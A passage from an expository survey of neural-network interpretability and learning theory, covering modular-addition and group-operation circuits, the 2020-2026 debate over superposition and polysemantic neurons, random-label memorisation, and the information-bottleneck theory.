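| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the pizza algorithm cannot determine which slice the midpoint belongs to. A network can make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues turned this contrast into a measurement called distance irrelevance. It is the average spread in the correct answer's score among pairs of numbers with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference between the numbers largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm. The network with constant attention had a value of 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention had 0.85.

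The second measurement compares how the output responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings first, so the same change to either has the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The average cosine between the output's gradients with respect to the two embeddings was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

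When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the network's scores and the pizza formula about 99%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like a reasonable fit. The pizza algorithm was the better explanation of this network because it correctly predicted which sums would get weak scores.

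This did not refute the clock explanation for networks with ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks probably combine the two. Many others use neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these other networks do addition.

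### Combining shuffles

Addition modulo a prime is a group, a set with a rule for combining its elements in which every element can be undone. Another group is S5, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. A network trained on this group receives two shuffles, y followed by x, and must output the single shuffle z that has the same effect.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that replaces the elements of a group with matrices. (A "representation" in this sense is a set of matrices and not a list of activations.) If ρ(x) is the matrix for x, multiplying ρ(x) by ρ(y) gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network would then score each answer z by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

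ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)

where z⁻¹ undoes z. For one set of matrices that the network used, the trace equals the number of cards that z puts in the right place, minus 1. It is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock formula is a special case.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces for two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variance in the output scores. Using only those traces as the output reduced the loss by 70%. The sets of matrices that a network learned varied between training runs.

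*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) challenged this explanation with one that needs no matrix multiplication. A coset here is a set of shuffles such as "all those that move card 2 to place 4". Each neuron gets one contribution from x and one from y, and each contribution depends only on which coset that shuffle belongs to. The two contributions cancel when the combined shuffle moves a particular card to a particular place. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and favour answers that move that card elsewhere.

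Interventions could not settle the dispute. The results were consistent with the coset explanation, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, got similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true.

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons had the properties described by both earlier explanations, and proved that the two properties together determine a neuron's form much more precisely. For the set of matrices described above, their formula amounts to giving each of the five places a number t. The neuron for card j and place i calculates

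ReLU(t(place from which x moves a card to i) − t(place to which y moves card j))

If those are the same place, the combined shuffle moves card j to place i and the neuron is inactive. An active neuron lowers the score of every answer that moves card j to place i, so the right answer never loses points. Suppose a wrong answer swaps two cards, and y moves those cards to places numbered 1 and 4. One neuron gives ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 and another gives ReLU(1 − 4) = 0, so the answer loses 3 points.

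There is one neuron for each combination of card and place, 25 in all. This count also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw networks learn this set of matrices much more often than another set of the same size. According to the new formula, the other set needs at least 100 neurons.

### Using proofs to compare explanations

Wu and colleagues then compared the explanations by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. From the explanation, a program builds an idealised network and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores every other answer. It also calculates the most that the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 8 and the difference can be at most 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could be 10, the program proves nothing about that input, although the network may still be right. The share of inputs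 with a large enough margin is the guaranteed minimum accuracy.

One could prove a network's accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the proof faster. In tests on 100 networks, trying every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed that every network was completely accurate. The proof from the unified explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The coset explanation never gave a guarantee above 0%. The representation-theory explanation also gave no useful guarantee, because it did not specify how the neurons multiply matrices.

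Inspecting the unified explanation's failures showed that 45 of the 100 networks differed from it, for example because their neurons did not all use the same numbers t. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Both earlier explanations described individual neurons correctly in all 100 networks but left out how the neurons work together.

A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one is not strong evidence against it. Wu and colleagues had to turn the informal coset explanation into a program themselves, and they acknowledge that their assumptions may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. Proofs also cannot distinguish between explanations that lead to the same idealised network, such as "count minus twice the overlap" and "OR minus AND", because both would give the same guarantee.

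### Explanations that serve a purpose

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling what the network does. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, anyone who wants to predict the effect of changing h1 or h2 can choose whichever is more convenient, "count minus twice the overlap" or "OR minus AND".

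Some rival explanations are still better than others. Someone who removes all but one circle from an addition network needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because only the pizza algorithm fails on numbers at opposite sides of the circle. Researchers also have to say in advance which inputs and interventions the explanation should cover. The flexible maps that fitted random language models predicted the effects of swaps perfectly for familiar names, but they would not help anyone predict the effects for new names.

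## Do neurons mix unrelated concepts? A theory tested from 2020 to 2026

Any explanation of a network has to divide it into parts, and single neurons would be the most convenient ones. If each neuron had one job, researchers could describe a network neuron by neuron and read its circuits from the weights between them. In the early 2020s, many researchers came to believe that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and they built new tools to separate those concepts. In 2026, several groups tested this belief again and found much less mixing.

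### A neuron for cats and cars

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying neurons, mostly in the image classifier Inception V1, and concluded in *Zoom In* that the typical neuron is understandable. One of their strongest examples was a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. Synthesised images, photographs and artificial drawings all supported this description. When they rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron's activation gradually fell as the next neuron's rose. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

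Other neurons did not fit a single description. Neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The synthesised images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns, which is evidence against the neuron detecting some subtle similarity between cats and cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

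To explain these neurons, they proposed that a network spreads some features over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. They called this superposition. In their example circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If later neurons could recover the car feature from that combination, that layer would not need a neuron just for cars.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, which lie along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each feature changes both neurons, so both neurons look polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because there are no more features than neurons and the two directions are perpendicular.

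### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can arise in a small network trained on artificial data. Each input x is a list of features. Every feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to recover the original:

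h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the table W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises

loss = Σ I(i) × (x(i) − x′(i))²

where I(i) is the importance of feature i. Without the ReLU, the network stores only as many features as h has dimensions and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, it can store more if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually 0.

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single number h. The network could use h for the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it could store them in opposite directions:

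h = x1 − x2

x1′ = ReLU(h), x2′ = ReLU(−h)

If x1 is 0.8 and x2 is 0, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If x1 is 0.8 and x2 is 0.6, then h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, both wrong by 0.6. Sharing therefore causes errors only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature and p²/3 for sharing:

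| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if h stores one feature | Loss if both share h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is the better of the two when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, their networks first learned such opposite pairs and then more crowded arrangements. For example, five features can share a plane if their directions are spaced 72 degrees apart. When one feature has a value of 1, the overlap gives its two neighbours 0.31 and the other two −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' values, but it also lowers the correct value to 0.69 unless the network compensates with longer directions.

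The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this applies to real networks. The list h has no activation function, so its individual numbers have no special status. In this respect, h is more like a transformer's residual stream than the neurons of an MLP block. Elhage and colleagues also built toy models that compute absolute values in superposition, which is closer to what neurons do.

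### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in overlapping directions, researchers could either train networks that don't or separate the features afterwards. Bricken and colleagues tried the first approach and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each one determines the next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

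Bricken and colleagues therefore chose the second approach and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the features. Neurons in their small language model seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### The car circuit, reinterpreted

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the *Zoom In* team had misread the car circuit. They had assumed that later neurons recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, but no later neuron does. Cammarata now attributes the circuit to ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no other published circuit that would fit the original interpretation.

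Nothing retrieves the stored feature in the original example, which is strong evidence against that example because storing a feature is useless if it is never retrieved. The lack of other published examples is weaker evidence, because researchers who believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts mostly stopped tracing circuits between neurons.

Cammarata also blames the old network and the tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception V1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

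Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should have done so more often. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several neurons. According to Africa's (2026) summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, layers with very few neurons also stayed interpretable, and SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

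This is the best evidence in the essay because the two theories predict different results. However, "easily interpretable" is a judgement, made here by someone who already favoured one of the theories. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the most important principal components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. AlexNet's age may explain the difference, but then neurons would be easy to interpret only in some architectures.

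### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's new uses develop from its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find no obvious connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

With enough intermediate steps, one could invent a link between almost any two concepts, so a plausible story about a trained neuron is weak evidence. But the explanation also predicts that the intermediate step appears before the concept it leads to. Researchers can check this in copies of the network saved during training, and it would count against the theory if "do it yourself" often appeared before "diy". Cammarata reports seeing the expected pattern wherever neurons were followed through training, including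 in the hardest-to-interpret neurons of a retrained Inception V1.

### What the 90% estimate counts

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The term "pole" comes from the way many recent models calculate a neuron's activation, as a product of two numbers called the gate g and the up value u:

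a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + exp(−g))

If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is 5.7, and if u is −2 it is −5.7. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, so the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and these are its two poles.

Counting the poles separately makes sense because they push the residual stream in opposite directions. But it hides the simplest kind of superposition in the toy model, where one number is positive for one feature and negative for another. Even if the two features were unrelated, this count would still include two clean poles.

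The estimate is far higher than earlier ones. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In OpenAI's study of GPT-2, which Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard have changed since, so we cannot tell how much of the increase comes from cleaner neurons.

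The answer also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated uses, because the tool used only the preceding text, until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons showed no arbitrary mixture in their strong activations. Cammarata calls the theory a working hypothesis and advises against taking any single score too literally.

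### Removing the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide measurements to go with the essay, which Cammarata also worked on. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small networks (the experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

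If the original loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. That is a small drop given how many activations were discarded, which suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong ones.

The 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. In the follow-up *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons with this expert included, compared with 7.8% without it. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

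The follow-up also measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons rose, however:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
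| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures show that explaining a single prediction in terms of neurons becomes a bigger task as models grow, even though the share of neurons needed falls. They are not evidence that neurons mix concepts, since a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each had one clear function.

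The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert a narrow group of tokens, and any neuron will seem more selective when tested only on such a group. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues used may behave differently, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing.

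### Predicting activations from descriptions

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's functions by its circuits. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier parts of the model caused it and how later parts use it, then group activations with similar causes and uses into "modes". Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons are still polysemantic by this definition.

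As a baseline, the study applies the analysis to random directions, which are random combinations of neurons. A high share of clean neurons supports the theory only to the extent that it exceeds the share of clean random directions.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text rarely comes close to matching the description. Distinguishing passages about the Titanic from passages about other shipwrecks would be harder.

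Simulation is a more demanding test. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. On average, the predicted values undid 73% of the increase in loss that the best possible replacement would have undone. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would undo 0.008 of this, predicted values that undid 0.006 would score 75%. The result is good evidence that the descriptions capture most of what the strong activations contribute, but the test does not cover the weak ones. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

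The choice of text matters for all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that an explanation is most valuable in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing the neurons on gibberish, on tokens that cause strange behaviour, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The themes of BERT's neurons changed from one dataset to the next, which is a good reason to run these tests.

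### What a neuron adds to the output

Most evidence of polysemanticity concerns the inputs that activate a neuron. But whatever the input, a neuron in an MLP block adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) therefore examined these output vectors as well as the inputs.

The vectors were interpreted with the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients averaged over many token positions to estimate which concepts a vector in the middle of a model represents. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

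One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John. Its inputs make the neuron look like a mix of software and scripture, but its output has the same function in both cases. This explains why the model writes "John", but not how it distinguishes the two Johns.

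The 1% figure depends on the lens, which could miss a second concept. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients and developed a better version of the lens that mostly discards them. Repeating the count with this version would show how much the figure depends on the lens used.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. We would not expect this from the original account of the car circuit, in which the car was supposed to be in neurons for unrelated things.

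### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier in 2026, Arora and colleagues had shown that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features. They think earlier comparisons measured MLP blocks in the wrong place. Those comparisons used the block's output, after it has combined its neurons' activations into a vector for the residual stream, where individual numbers have no special status. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these outputs. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

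They used the method to trace how Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The model's top answer changed for every group except the one for the concept of a state. Across 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

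These interventions show that single neurons can have large and predictable effects. The labels are less certain because the researchers chose the neurons partly for their descriptions, and some of the descriptions don't fit. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

### Superposition outside the neurons

Even if neurons don't mix unrelated concepts, the residual stream could still use superposition, because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream. Another reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources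 than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting MLP blocks into parts, which produced fewer active parts than neurons.

Compression in the stream makes the connections between neurons harder to read, even if each neuron is clear. The direct connection from one neuron to a later one depends on the overlap between the direction the first writes along and the direction the second reads along. If the first writes along (1, 0) and the second reads along (0.31, 0.95), the overlap is 0.31, even if no text ever activates both. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study such misleading connections, called interference weights, in a one-layer transformer. They also recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. To read a circuit from the weights,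 researchers first have to identify which connections the model uses.

Superposition can also group related concepts. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network like the toy model to compress Wikipedia passages, each represented by which of 10,000 common words it contained. These words are correlated, unlike the features in the original toy model. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, which helped the network because the presence of one makes the other more likely. The twelve months formed a circle. The clusters faded in a network with 800 dimensions, but returned when training penalised large weights, as training does for many language models.

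According to Prieto and colleagues, a compressed network may group related concepts because it is short of space. Much of the recent argument treats a neuron that represents related concepts as evidence against superposition, but this inference assumes that superposition always groups concepts arbitrarily. The 2026 studies are therefore better evidence against arbitrary mixing than against superposition in general.

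### From neurons to behaviour

A list of what every neuron does would not explain how a model writes a program or deceives someone. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

Some practical results are encouraging. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their inputs and outputs without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training.

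Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now concentrates on describing models at several levels of abstraction and on research that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. This change in priorities is not evidence about whether neurons mix unrelated concepts.

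### Observations that would decide the matter

A blind comparison would test whether neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. Researchers would choose neurons at random and fix the range of activations in advance. Raters would see two groups of passages and judge whether they were related, without knowing whether the groups came from one neuron or two. If neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, raters should judge groups from the same neuron to be related as often as groups from different neurons. The test should also include random directions and cover weak activations and unusual text. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test the 90% estimate directly.

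To show that superposition occurs among neurons, researchers would need to find a circuit that, unlike the car circuit, spreads a concept over neurons with unrelated functions and recovers it in a later neuron from their combination. Removing that combination should stop the model from using the concept but leave the neurons' other functions mostly intact. One such circuit would prove that this kind of storage exists. To find out how common it is, researchers would need to search for many randomly chosen concepts that the model is known to use, and report how often they found a dedicated neuron, a group of related neurons or a combination of unrelated ones.

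Another test would be to repeat the smaller-network experiment on language models, with raters who do not know the size of each model. It would support the 2022 theory if neurons in the smaller models mix more unrelated concepts, and Cammarata's theory if they only become broader.

Researchers can also measure how much weak activations matter by removing them. When Tigges and colleagues did this, average loss rose by 2.9%, but an average over ordinary text can hide a large increase on a few difficult tokens. If a model without its weak activations fails at long calculations or unfamiliar puzzles, descriptions of the strong activations leave out something its most complex behaviour depends on.

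## Testing general theories of how networks learn

The dispute about neurons concerns what trained networks contain. Other theories are meant to explain how networks learn and why they work on new data. Because these theories are meant to apply to networks in general, an experiment on one ordinary network can refute them.

### Networks that memorise random labels

A network that gets all its training examples right may still fail on new ones. The generalisation gap is the network's error on new examples minus its error on the training examples. Classical learning theory explains a small gap by limited capacity, which is roughly the variety of labellings that a class of models can fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if the capacity is low enough for the number of training examples, every model in the class will probably have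 about the same error on new data as on the training data.

Capacity depends on more than the number of weights. The curves sin(ax) have one adjustable number, a, but infinite capacity. Still, capacity tends to grow with network size, and successful networks often had many more weights than training examples. The theory could still hold if ordinary training only ever reached a small set of simple functions.

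In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether training is limited to simple functions by replacing the correct labels of a training set with random ones. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a training method with this limit should fail to fit them. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and switched off regularisers, techniques meant to prevent memorising.

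| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, using the same settings as for the true labels and taking not much longer. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could even memorise labels for images of pure noise.

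The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points when trained on true labels and 90 when trained on random ones. The architecture, training method and number of examples are the same in both cases, so any guarantee that depends only on these must allow for a gap of 90 points and cannot explain the gap of 14.

This rules out several standard explanations at once. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels σ(i), each +1 or −1:

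R = average over σ of [max over h of (1/n) Σ σ(i)h(x(i))]

If the class contains a model h that matches every label, each product is 1, so R is also 1, its highest possible value. Uniform stability measures how much a training method's result can change when one example changes. It fails for a similar reason, since it does not depend on the labels.

Regularisers don't reconcile the theory with the results either. Random cropping and weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, so most of its success did not depend on them. On ImageNet, a network with dropout and weight decay still memorised 91% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

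*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the result shows only that explanations based on architecture alone are usually too weak, not that networks cannot generalise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can help or hurt a network that then learns a real task.

### Simplicity instead of capacity

If the whole class of networks is not simple, perhaps the particular network that training finds is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older mathematics already covers this case. Suppose we fix a code for describing models before seeing the data, and the trained model takes K bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ,

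test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and no training errors, a model that takes 10,000 bits has a test error of at most 26%. Random labels for ten classes take about 3.3 bits each, so a model that has memorised 50,000 of them generally needs at least 166,000 bits. The limit is then 107%, which promises nothing. Unlike a capacity bound, this one can tell the two cases apart.

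Wilson also argues that the behaviour isn't unique to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model, can fit partly random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still do reasonably well on new photographs, as networks do.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that just call the trained model "simple". The length of a model's description depends on the code, and any model has a short description in some code. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual models to good generalisation. Wilson's bound, which resembles such a theorem, works because only a few models can have short descriptions in any one code. It would work just as well with a code that gave short descriptions to strange models, provided that one of them fitted the data.

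The choice of simplicity measure also matters in practice. For linear models, the usual training method finds the solution with the smallest weights (the minimum norm) among those that fit the training data perfectly. Having small weights seems a natural kind of simplicity. But when Zhang and colleagues trained linear models on handwritten digits, adding a preprocessing step raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while reducing the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

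*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on measuring the description length of large models. A student model generates texts, and a teacher model selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting weights and random seed can regenerate the texts, so the code only has to record the teacher's choices, which takes few bits when the two models already agree. For language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the code needs only about one bit per weight. It gives the best guarantees so far for models with a billion weights, and these get tighter as the models grow.

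This is a good answer to Zhang and colleagues' complaint that nobody had a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple. Strictly, the code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. The answer also doesn't explain why training finds models that compress so well.

### The information plane

Another theory says that networks generalise because their layers discard information about the input that they don't need. To test it, one has to measure the information in a layer. The entropy of a variable, in bits, is

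H = −Σ p log2 p

where p is the probability of each value. The mutual information between the input X and a layer's activations T is

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

which is the uncertainty about the activations minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the input. In an ordinary trained network the input determines the activations, so the second term is 0.

If the four input combinations of the small network that detects "exactly one input is on" are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits. The hidden point is (1,0) half of the time and each of the other two points a quarter of the time, so I(X;T) is 1.5 bits. The hidden layer determines the correct answer Y, which carries 1 bit, so I(T;Y) is 1 bit. The layer has discarded half a bit because it does not record which input is on when only one is, and the answer does not depend on that.

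The information plane is a plot with a layer's information about the input, I(X;T), on the horizontal axis and its information about the answer, I(T;Y), on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves during training. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby made such plots in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). The layers first gained information about both the input and the answer. They then lost information about the input during a longer phase, which became known as the compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that compression explains why networks generalise, and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step.

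### How the compression phase disappeared

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and found the compression phase again. The network has layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and sorts 4,096 equally likely inputs into two classes. Its hidden units use the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate the information, the code divides this range into 30 equal bins and treats all activations in a bin as the same.

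Saxe and colleagues then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations. Information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU when they trained larger networks on handwritten digits and estimated the information with a more sophisticated method.

A single hidden unit is enough to explain the difference. Suppose its activation is tanh(wX), where X is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and the activations are divided into 30 bins as before. If the weight w is 0.01, all the activations are close to zero and fall into the two middle bins, which gives 1 bit of information. If w is 1, they spread over all the bins and give 4.9 bits. If w is 100, nearly all are close to −1 or 1, and the information falls to about 1.2 bits. Weights tend to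 grow during training, so the measured information first rises and then falls. With ReLU, half of the activations are 0, but the others spread over more bins of a fixed width as the weight grows.

The fall in measured mutual information depends on the bins. Tanh never gives two different inputs the same activation, so the unit has lost no information, and for a continuous input the true mutual information is infinite. In the experiment with 4,096 inputs, the true mutual information would stay at 12 bits as long as no two inputs produced identical activations. The bins are not part of the network, and later layers can still use differences between activations in the same bin.

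Saxe and colleagues tested the other two claims. They found that some networks generalised without a compression phase, while others had one and still failed to generalise. Compression was also about as strong when they trained on all the examples at every step, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. Layers did discard information from irrelevant parts of the input, but they did so while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase.

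### What remains of compression

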